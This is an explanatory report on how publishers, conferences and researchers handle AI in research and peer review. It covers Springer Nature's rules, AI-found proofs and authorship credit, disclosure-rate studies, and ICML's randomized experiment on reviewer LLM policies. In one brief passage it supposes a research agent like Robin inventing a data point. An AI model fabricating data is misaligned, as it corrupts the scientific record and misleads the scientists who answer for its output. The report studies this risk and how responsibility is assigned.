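| Disclosed work | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes a hypothesis, and people test it and interpret the result | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI proposes the hypothesis and interprets the data, and people check both | Not allowed | Allowed with oversight |
| AI finds a proof, a computer checks it, and people sign the paper | Probably not allowed | Allowed if the people can answer for it |
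| AI does any of this and appears as an author | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The strict reading would be hard to enforce, so a team would benefit from hiding AI's part in its conclusion. Under the permissive reading, a person may "verify" a conclusion by reading it and finding it plausible, and an editor would have trouble telling that from a real check.

### Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment

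*Nature*, Springer Nature's best-known journal, published a paper in 2026 on Robin, a system built by the research non-profit FutureHouse. Robin combines several AI agents that search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. In a 2025 preprint, its developers described using it to seek treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested treating it by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and picked out ripasudil, a drug already used in Japan for glaucoma. People ran the laboratory tests, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to try next.

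This is close to the hardest case under the framework, because AI supplied the hypothesis, the experimental plan and much of the interpretation. On the strict reading, the interpretation alone should have ruled the paper out. On the permissive reading, the paper is acceptable because it was about Robin's part in the work and nobody presented Robin's ideas as human. The research predates the September rules, so it doesn't show how editors now apply them. But it would be odd for Springer Nature to have written a rule that bars the kind of paper its leading journal had recently chosen to publish.

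The human authors could also take responsibility for the laboratory work. They could explain how they grew the cells, what they measured and whether the drug had the predicted effect, even though they had not thought of the drug themselves. An AI-led study that only reanalyses existing data offers fewer such checks, so an editor would have good reason to ask more about it.

If an agent like Robin invented a data point, Resnik and colleagues would hold the scientists responsible. They admit this may seem harsh, since we don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But a student can take the blame, and if the scientists don't take it for an AI agent, no one will. United States federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness as well as intent, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output.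 They also want clearer guidance on the difference between negligence and recklessness.

### When nobody derived the result but anyone can check it

In mathematics, people can now be even less involved in producing a result. OpenAI has released a set of papers called *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In a statement that Silicon Reckoner quotes, the company says that its system generated the mathematical arguments. Staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and to formalise the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone with the files can run that check.

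That removes one of the main reasons for wanting an accountable author. Readers of the invented study of nurses' blood pressure have to trust that the team took the readings, whereas Lean can check that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it.

Someone still needs to confirm that the formal theorem is the one described in the paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors can enter when people or programs translate between human concepts and computer code. If a mistake in a definition means that no object satisfies it, Lean will accept almost any claim about "all" such objects, because there are none to contradict it. Only a person who knows the subject is likely to notice that the theorem applies to nothing.

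Lean also doesn't check whether a paper credits earlier work or whether anyone can follow it. Mathematicians have set up a public repository to correct incomplete citations and unclear proofs in the papers OpenAI released in October, according to *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026). In August, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. A person who signs such a paper should also be answerable for its citations and clarity.

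Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, proposes that authors should be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution. Under this standard, they needn't be able to produce the result from scratch, but they can't give the AI's output as their justification. A mathematician who has read the formal definitions, followed the main ideas and traced the earlier work would meet the standard without having found the proof. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the file can defend the claim that the theorem is true, but can't explain why.

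Whether that matters depends on what mathematics is for. The Leiden Declaration values proofs for their certainty and for the understanding they give. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to expand public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discovery. An unexplained proof is unfinished on either view, though on Juhász's view it already has value.

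Springer Nature's principle that AI must not determine conclusions doesn't fit mathematics well. The nurses' data might support a bold conclusion or a cautious one, and choosing between them takes judgement, whereas a theorem's truth doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If editors applied the strict reading to mathematics, they would reject the AI-generated conclusions that are easiest to verify.

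They could reasonably ask for a fuller account of the method instead. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that a statement such as "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1" only distributes credit. Mathematicians have rarely needed a methods section because they all worked in much the same way, but Huiberts thinks AI-assisted papers now need one, which could fill a page. Springer Nature already directs authors to describe research uses of AI in the Methods section, but most mathematics papers don't have one.

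### The dispute over credit in mathematics

Abrishami found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that 6% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. There is no agreed way to give that credit. *Quanta Magazine* described the main positions that November in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* OpenAI signs its papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and the Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans.

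OpenAI defends its practice as honest. It takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but says that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. One of the Leiden Declaration's authors, whom Harris quotes anonymously, called this "very clever and extremely political". When a company takes "all responsibility and no credit" for its staff, the credit goes to a product that the company sells.

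Many people share this suspicion about motives. When students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems with AI, several thousand people signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the signers feared AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". OpenAI and Anthropic both later left the event. But a commercial motive doesn't make OpenAI's description of the proofs false.

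Naming the company as an author raises separate problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed a geometry result that OpenAI had obtained with an internal model. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the result in his own paper, and the blog's writer could not think of a better byline than Sawin and OpenAI if the two papers were ever merged. The writer argues that once OpenAI releases the model, it becomes a tool, and an outsider who solves a problem with it need only disclose its role. This makes sense for accountability, because the outsider chose the problem and decided to publish, but less sense for credit, since the model may have done the same work before its release as after it.

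The Leiden Declaration, which more than 4,400 people have signed and the International Mathematical Union endorses, says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". This is a good reason to search for and cite the earlier work that a model drew on, but not to credit whoever typed the prompt, who may have contributed less than any of the people whose work was in the training data. The declaration doesn't settle which humans should get the credit when none of them found the proof.

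Harris, who helped to write it, accepts that its position on authorship is political rather than logically deduced. Other fields have made similar choices. In Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, Harris recalls that in 1988 the council of a particle detector project decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of all its physics papers. The engineers would be authors of only the first, a distinction that doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "author".

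The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, requires each author to be an identifiable human being and doesn't allow collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name individual people as authors to publish there. At Springer Nature, a paper that lists Claude as an author would be red. The AI policy doesn't mention companies as authors, but it requires human accountability, which suggests that an editor would ask for people's names.

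A statement of who did what would serve readers better than any of these bylines. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), which proposes a site where mathematicians could examine AI-generated results, separates generating a proof from verifying it. Someone chose the problem, designed the prompts and selected the final argument, while the AI system generated the text. A paper could list who did each of these things and name the AI system next to the proof. People would still sign the paper and take responsibility for it, but nobody would have to pretend to have found the argument. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each AI research agent an identifier, like the serial number on a laboratory microscope, so that others can trace its errors across papers without calling it an author.

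### Venues for AI-led work

Springer Nature has started a journal for research that relies on AI, the *Cureus Journal of AI-Augmented Research*. It accepts work showing how AI is advancing research in any discipline, and promises rigorous standards of transparency, reproducibility and validation. In a survey for Springer Nature, 61% of researchers said they would consider submitting to an AI-integrated journal, which suggests some demand.

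The journal belongs to Cureus, a medical publisher within Springer Nature that announced stricter AI terms in 2025 and declared that "authorship is a human right". The two positions are compatible if AI may do much of the research but only people can be named as authors. The new journal only slightly supports this permissive reading, because a team can use AI to sort a million images and still draw every conclusion itself.

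Researchers at Stanford University tried the opposite rule in October 2025. Their online conference, Agents4Science, required each paper to have an AI system as first author and used AI systems as reviewers. Authors filled in a checklist on how much of the hypothesis, design, analysis and writing had come from AI. Springer Nature couldn't accept those bylines, but the checklist would give its editors far more information than the standard promise of full accountability. The bylines correctly showed who had done most of the work, but a reader who found a mistake would still have had to contact a person.

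## Do authors disclose AI use when journals ask them to?

Until recently, very few authors disclosed AI use when journals asked them to. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025), the largest study so far, compared journals with and without an AI policy. It covered 5,114 journals, all from the most cited quarter of their fields, and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

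About 70% of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI but required disclosure, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529.

The amount of AI text grew quickly from 2023, both at journals with an AI policy and at those without one. He and Bu measured growth as the monthly change in the logarithm of the AI share. It averaged 0.042 at journals with a policy and 0.059 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and in countries where English isn't the main language.

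He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that AI text was still about 40 times as common as disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of AI use included a disclosure. He and Bu suggested stigma as a reason, along with poor knowledge of the rules and doubt about what they cover, but they didn't test these explanations.

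### Measuring AI text across a group of papers

It is hard to prove that an LLM wrote a particular paper. It is much easier to estimate how much AI text a large group of papers contains, because LLMs overuse certain words. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1% of the abstracts people wrote before ChatGPT and in 11% of abstracts by an LLM. If a share *s* of new abstracts comes from an LLM, the word should appear in this share of them:

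(1 − *s*) × 1% + *s* × 11%

If it actually appears in 3%, then *s* is 20%. He and Bu used much the same method on all adjectives at once, choosing the share that made the observed word counts most likely. The result doesn't show which abstracts involved AI, or whether an LLM wrote a few entirely or lightly edited many.

The method can also mistake human writing for AI writing. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It attributed 1.9% of ordinary research papers and 13.1% of review papers to AI. After correcting for these errors, Elazar and Antoniak estimated that AI accounted for 18.9% of ordinary computer science preprints and 28.2% of review papers in 2025. A commercial detector that had made no such errors on the older papers gave higher figures for 2025, 23.3% and 43.3%.

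*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reached a similar order of magnitude with a simpler method. Gray counted papers that contained at least two of eight words LLMs use unusually often, such as "crucial" and "noteworthy", then calculated how many there would have been in 2024 if the fastest growth of earlier years had continued. The actual number was about 730,000 higher, a difference equal to 12% of that year's papers. The same calculation for "red", "blue" and "yellow" found almost no change, so the increase is unlikely to be the result of the database indexing more text.

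These word lists go out of date, though. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026), a study of 1.8 million engineering articles, found that "crucial" became 21% less common between the first and second halves of 2025, while "paradigm" became 78% more common. Newer models may use different words, or authors may be deleting the words best known as signs of AI use. People may also pick up an LLM's vocabulary from reading, without using one. The estimates are good enough to show that AI text is common and has grown fast, but an exact ratio such as 40 to one is less reliable.

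### Did the silent authors break the rules?

He and Bu's comparison of growth rates can't show whether authors disclose AI use, because nearly all the policies asked authors to declare it rather than avoid it. If every author at a journal had used AI and declared it, the amount of AI text would have risen sharply even though everyone followed the rules. He and Bu accept that such policies may not really be meant to prevent AI use.

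They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some journals in the first group may have had one for only a few weeks. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had had no policy in January. Because publication takes months, many authors whose papers appeared in early 2025 had probably finished writing before their journal had a rule.

The disclosure figures are more relevant, but they cover an early period. More than half of the 75,172 papers came out in 2023, and only 6% in 2025. At a rate of 0.43%, the 4,513 papers from 2025 would contain about 19 disclosures, so the 40-to-one ratio is based on very few papers. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures were in journals with a policy, but about 70% of journals had one, so there is no sign that policies made authors more likely to disclose AI use. However, 76 papers are too few to settle the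 question.

The sample also overrepresented open-access journals. Two thirds of the full texts that He and Bu obtained came from journals where more than three quarters of the articles are open access, compared with 27% of all the papers they had records for. Cokyasar thinks this is probably why they found so few disclosures. Open-access samples contain fewer papers from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate AI declaration.

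The biggest problem is that many journals, including Springer Nature's, still exempted AI copy editing at the time, so authors could often comply without disclosing AI use. He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish language polishing from text that an LLM wrote.

The exemption accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If three quarters of the AI text came from copy editing that authors didn't have to declare, then 10 of every 40 papers' worth of AI text would still have needed a declaration, and only one had it. Even that one may have been voluntary, because most of the disclosures He and Bu found were for writing and editing help. Authors seem most willing to declare the uses that concern journals least. Gray cites an earlier study in which around 80% of disclosing authors reported proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% reported generating text.

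### More recent disclosure rates

Disclosure is now far more common, at least in some fields. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined papers from two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR, and found far higher disclosure rates than He and Bu had.

| Papers | When | Share that disclose AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers in all fields, mostly open access | Early 2025 | 0.43% (writing help only) | He and Bu |
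| Engineering journal articles | 2025 | 3.7% (writing help only) | Cokyasar |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| New mathematics papers | November 2026 | About half | Quanta Magazine |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the fields and the definitions of disclosure differ. But disclosure can rise very quickly within a field. Abrishami put the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use at 25% in August 2026, roughly double the share three months earlier. In engineering, Cokyasar found one disclosure among the sampled articles from 2023, then disclosures in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025.

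Disclosure seems to depend heavily on where a journal asks for it. In Cokyasar's sample, 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 articles disclosed AI use, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with a disclosure, and the 2025 rate falls to 1.3% when Elsevier is excluded. Elsevier gives authors a standard declaration to fill in and the other publishers mostly don't, which probably explains the gap better than a difference in honesty between engineers.

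ICLR made the section on AI use mandatory for its 2027 conference. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions, and none said that the authors had used no AI. In 61 papers the authors reported only help with text and similar tasks, while in 98 they reported more, such as code, research advice or an AI agent that ran experiments. A year earlier, 96.5% of ICLR's disclosures had mentioned editing and only 16.1% code. The change can't all be due to the mandatory section, because AI also became much better at research in the meantime.

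A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee useful disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions. It said that an LLM had been used only to polish the writing, not for the ideas, methods or experiments. That may have been true of all 95 papers, but authors who copy a statement may not have checked that it fits their own work.

### What researchers say they do

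Researchers say they disclose AI use far more often than their papers show. Trivedi and colleagues describe the survey by Springer Nature and TBI Communications, in which 39% of roughly 1,000 respondents said they always disclosed AI use and a third said they never had. Among respondents in medicine, 70% said they always did and 9% said they never did. But a review of over 2,000 medical education articles, cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, found disclosures in only about 2.5% of them.

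Some of this difference has innocent explanations. An author who used no AI for a paper has nothing to disclose, and some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Respondents who say they "always" disclose may mean whenever the rules require it, which might be almost never under the copy-editing exemption. But people tend to describe their own conduct favorably, so the 39% is probably too high. The figure of one third who never disclosed may overstate nondisclosure if it includes people who hardly use AI.

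The Oxford University Press survey is more helpful on the reasons for silence. Heaton reports these answers from more than 2,600 researchers:

- 74% were unclear about which AI uses they should disclose.
- 44% were concerned that disclosure would harm how others see their work.
- 36% kept records of their AI use during research.

One respondent had both of the first two problems. Unsure what to disclose, they said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable". The unclear rule led this person to actively hide their AI use, which is worse than the omission a publisher might expect.

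A lack of records may limit disclosure as much as the fear does. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* reports that nearly half of respondents to Springer Nature's March 2026 survey said they frequently used AI to gather information and to edit. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and keeps no log can't accurately describe that use a year later, even if they want to.

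### Does disclosure make readers trust a paper less?

Outside science, disclosing AI use usually lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants. Participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI, apparently because the use seemed less legitimate, and this happened whether or not participants had already suspected it. In an older experiment that Mirończuk describes, 402 members of the American public judged a researcher who delegated part of a project to an LLM. They trusted the researcher less, and expected less accurate work, than when the researcher delegated the same task to a PhD student. However, they weren't told whether anyone had checked the LLM's output, and members of the public don't review papers.

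Readers with relevant expertise seem more relaxed. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed abstracts to 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related subject. People had written some of the abstracts, and an LLM had rewritten others and generated the rest from the full paper. About half the participants were told which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table gives their average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

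| Abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, rewritten by an LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by an LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Disclosure didn't lower trust in any of the three versions. When participants saw them side by side and knew which was which, they strongly preferred the LLM-edited one. Similarly, *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, found that participants did not distrust text they knew came from AI.

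Akpinar and colleagues' comparison favors disclosure, however, because the readers who had to guess knew that AI might be involved and thought it likely even for abstracts that a person had written. The experiment therefore compared disclosed AI use with suspected AI use, whereas an author deciding whether to disclose may hope that readers won't think about AI at all. That hope is becoming less realistic. If readers suspect AI everywhere, staying silent no longer protects an author, and stating clearly that AI only edited the text may even help.

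Authors probably worry most about how reviewers will react to disclosure, and there is little evidence on this. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people edit AI-written abstracts, then had reviewers decide whether to accept them. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the abstracts when the people editing them knew that AI had written the draft, and 70.6% when they didn't, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.081). But the study tested how disclosure affected the people editing, not the reviewers.

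Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They tested AI reviewers instead. They took 150 ICLR submissions, changed only the statement, and had six AI models rate the versions from 0 to 10.

Statements about writing help, AI-written code or research advice did not significantly change the ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, with average changes between −0.07 and +0.13 points. Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings, by between 0.11 and 0.48 points, when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, in one case by more than 4 points.

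Even a small penalty can get a paper rejected. In a simulated conference that accepted the best 27.4% of papers, those three models rejected some of the papers they had accepted when they reviewed them again, and adding the statement about an agent raised that share by 8 to 18 percentage points. The papers were otherwise identical, so the disclosure caused the extra rejections. Leysen and colleagues point out that this rewards authors who understate what AI did.

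If human reviewers react in the same way, declaring a language edit does an author almost no harm, but admitting that AI ran the study may do considerable harm. That would discourage disclosure where editors need it most. Human reviewers may react differently, though. An experiment that varied only Springer Nature's AI Use Declaration would be cheap and well worth doing.

### Which causes of silence do the new rules address?

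Springer Nature has ended its copy-editing exemption, which was the most innocent reason for not disclosing AI use. If authors comply, disclosures in its journals should rise sharply in 2027, because so many people use AI to edit. A low rate will also be harder to excuse than the one He and Bu found. But many researchers see little need to disclose editing, and people are less likely to follow a rule they think is pointless, especially when nobody checks. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose 21 uses of AI. They rated editing for readability among the five least necessary to disclose, and generating synthetic data as the most necessary.

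The AI Use Declaration gives authors a fixed place to disclose AI use. Elsevier's figures suggest that this will help, but that many authors still won't disclose. Only 7.0% of Elsevier's engineering articles contained a disclosure statement in 2025, when AI use was already widespread. Some of the rest didn't need one, because Elsevier exempts basic grammar checks, but many probably did.

The new rules reduce authors' uncertainty about whether to declare a language edit, but help less with how much detail to give. He and Bu also blamed poor awareness of policies, which longer guidance won't fix if authors don't read it. Bu told The Scientist that researchers should receive more education and training.

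Springer Nature asks for dates and prompts, which gives authors a reason to log their AI use. Most don't do this yet, and those who have lost track of their prompts may decide that a vague declaration, or none, is safer than an incomplete one.

The rules do little directly to ease authors' fear of being penalized for disclosing AI use. Springer Nature doesn't promise authors that reviewers will ignore a declaration of permitted use, though it could easily tell reviewers to do so. The rules may still reduce the stigma by accident. A penalty does the most harm when few authors disclose, because reviewers compare their papers with others that appear to be free of AI. If nearly every paper declares at least some AI copy editing, the declaration will stop standing out. Leysen and colleagues similarly argue that rankings wouldn't change if every paper disclosed and lost the same number of points.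 They didn't test this, and their AI reviewers marked some papers down more than others.

Springer Nature doesn't ask for a declaration from authors who used no AI, so authors who want to hide their AI use can still leave it out. ICLR's AI-use section is mandatory, so authors who want to hide their use there have to write something false.

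## Do reviewers keep to limits on AI, and do the limits change reviews?

Reviewers often break limits on AI, and a large experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found that a total ban and a looser rule led to almost the same decisions. Computer science conferences review full papers much as journals do, and ICML had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 submissions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) reported the results of the experiment and a follow-up survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

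### Two policies at one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. In 2026 it ran two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They couldn't ask it to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or write an outline or a report.

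That is close to Springer Nature's policy, which lets AI support reviewers but not take over their critique or judgement. ICML was clearer, though. It listed the forbidden requests and let reviewers give a whole submission to any LLM service that didn't train on the text and limited how long it was stored. A personal subscription qualified if the reviewer had opted out of training, which might not satisfy Springer Nature. Kim and colleagues read *Nature*'s rule, as it stood in August 2026, as allowing only help with language, so even people who study these policies may interpret Springer Nature's wording differently.

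Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and half accepted either. The organisers randomized the policy only where this overrode nobody's choice, and they did so in two ways.

They began with the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy. They moved a random 10% (1,686 papers) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one. Comparing the two groups shows whether the policy affects a paper's outcome.

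Kim and colleagues also randomized reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLMs, putting 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. To remove the effect of differences between papers, they compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

### Almost the same decisions

ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the conservative policy and 26.5% of those it had left under the permissive one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The table gives the main results for papers.

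| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Average quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The comparison of reviewers also found almost no difference in scores or confidence.

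Reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy. The difference was 250 characters, or about 7%, in the comparison of papers and 199 characters, presumably the reported 5.5%, in the comparison of reviewers. Kim and colleagues give the increase as 5.5–7% in their abstract but 5.5–7.7% in their introduction. Neither comparison gives 7.7%, so the abstract's range seems right.

The quality ratings came from area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of several papers, much as a journal editor does. They rated reviews a little higher under the permissive policy, but adjusting for review length removes about half of the difference. Longer reviews may simply look better. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with text that added no useful information. The comparison of reviewers found no difference in quality, so the area chairs'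 ratings are weak evidence that limited AI help improves a review.

The experiment was big enough to rule out a large effect on acceptance, but not a difference of one or two percentage points. It also measured the effect of assigning a policy, not of using AI. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group of randomized reviewers through the AI detector Pangram, which classed 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive policy as written by a person. The ban therefore changed what some reviewers did, but even allowing for the detector's errors, many reviewers under the ban seem to have used AI. If the two groups had differed more in their use of AI, their reviews might have differed more too.

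Both policies also barred reviewers from letting AI judge the paper, so the experiment doesn't show that full delegation, which Springer Nature classes as red, would be harmless.

ICML also differs from a journal in ways that could hide an effect. Its papers received nearly four reviews on average, so one odd review mattered less than it would at a journal that uses two. Many of its reviewers were authors whom the conference required to review, and all reviewers worked to the same timetable. Journal reviewers are mostly volunteers and often see the revised paper. Machine-learning researchers probably know better than most what an LLM gets wrong.

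Still, the result is mildly reassuring for Springer Nature, because letting reviewers use AI for limited help probably won't much change which papers its journals accept. The old restriction could have been useful anyway, since it was largely meant to protect confidentiality, and scores and acceptance rates wouldn't show whether a manuscript had leaked.

### Who broke the rules, and why

Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of ICML's reviewers and area chairs in July 2026 and received 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 22.5% had used an LLM anyway. Of the 425 who said they had worked under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy forbade.

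Allowing some AI help may lead reviewers to take more, since a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can easily ask one more question. But the survey can't establish this, because most of the reviewers in it hadn't been randomized, and those who wanted to use AI could ask for the permissive policy. Reviewers may also find it easier to admit that they took a permitted use too far than that they broke a ban.

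The table shows the most common forbidden or unaddressed uses of AI among reviewers under the permissive policy. The last column is inferred from Springer Nature's examples and tests.

| Use of the LLM | Share of reviewers | ICML's permissive policy | Likely level at Springer Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed | Amber |
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | 24.2% | Forbidden | Amber, or red if AI leads the critique |
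| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed | Amber |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden | Red if AI supplies the assessment |
| Understanding, evaluating or answering authors' rebuttals | 15.3% | Not addressed | Amber, or red if AI decides whether the rebuttal succeeds |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden | Amber, or red if AI leads the critique |

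Asking an LLM to check a proof or an experiment is the most common of these, and Springer Nature's rules for reviewers don't mention it either. It is probably a good use of AI if the reviewer confirms each error the LLM reports. But a reviewer who relies on the LLM alone to decide that a proof is correct has delegated a large part of the job.

Reviewers who thought some of their LLM use might have been inappropriate mostly blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what was allowed. One said that the LLM might have influenced them to "change the final judgment". Springer Nature forbids reviewers from delegating their judgment in this way, but this reviewer seems to have done so without deciding to.

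Respondents asked for worked examples, which would help with the uncertainty but do little for reviewers with too many papers. Respondents also wanted fewer papers each and a private LLM, hosted by the conference and restricted to approved tasks. The assistant that Springer Nature is building with Google DeepMind could serve the same purpose as that LLM.

The rules restrained some reviewers. About half the reviewers in the survey hadn't used an LLM. Of those who explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy, 22.2% wanted to reach their own judgement, and 21.5% didn't trust an LLM with the task.

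The true rates of rule-breaking are probably higher than the survey suggests. The survey was voluntary, and only about 7% of reviewers answered. Those who had won a Gold award for their reviewing made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this barely changed the results, but it can't correct for rule-breakers who preferred not to answer. Kim and colleagues also excluded the 1–2% of reviewers whom the conference had already caught. Another 124 respondents said they weren't sure which policy they had worked under, and some of them may have been reluctant to say.

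Springer Nature's requirement to use a secure or institutionally approved tool may be the hardest to keep. Of the accounts whose type ICML reviewers specified, only 16.2% were enterprise or university accounts. Most were standard subscriptions, which ICML accepted if the reviewer had opted out of training. A reviewer who used the same kind of subscription for a Springer Nature journal could easily break its rule, even without asking the chatbot anything improper.

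The survey also covered 160 area chairs. ICML had given them no specific guidance on AI, and nearly half had used an LLM for their duties. Among those who described how they used one, 45.8% had asked it to synthesise the reviews. Journal editors also have to reconcile conflicting reports, so many of them probably use LLMs this way too.

About 76% of reviewers who had used an LLM said it had saved them time, and about 76% said it had improved their reviews. The experiment gives little support for the claim that LLMs improve reviews, but it didn't measure how long reviewing took. If an LLM lets a reviewer write an equally good report in less time, that is still a benefit.

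### Do AI-assisted reviews give higher scores?

The earlier *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI-assisted reviews are more favorable to authors. The researchers ran an AI detector on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. After subtracting the detector's false-positive rate on pre-ChatGPT reviews, they estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. Nearly half of all submissions had at least one such review.

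Russo Latona and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper. Scores in the AI-assisted ones averaged 0.14 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. This small difference can matter when a paper is close to the threshold for acceptance.

To see whether AI assistance affected decisions, the researchers took papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and matched each with a paper on a similar topic that had none. The two papers in each pair had the same number of reviews and the same scores, except for one. For example, a paper with scores of 5 and 6 from people and 8 from an AI-assisted reviewer might be matched with one that had 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

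AI may not be the cause, because this was not a randomized experiment. Comparing reviews of the same paper accounts for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use an LLM may have less time or experience, and might have given generous scores without it.

The ICML experiment doesn't have this problem, but it can't settle the question either. Its permissive policy raised the share of reviews with signs of AI by only about 13 percentage points. If AI assistance added 0.14 points on ICLR's scale, the policy would have raised average scores by about 0.01 points on ICML's shorter scale. Even the larger gap in AI use that reviewers reported in the survey, 22.5% compared with 91.5%, would imply a rise of only about 0.05 points. The comparison of reviewers had a margin of error of about 0.07 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one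 Russo Latona and colleagues found.

### AI feedback on reviews that people have written

AI can also comment on a review instead of helping to write it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on this at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system of five LLMs read the paper and the review and sent the reviewer private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the papers' authors never saw them.

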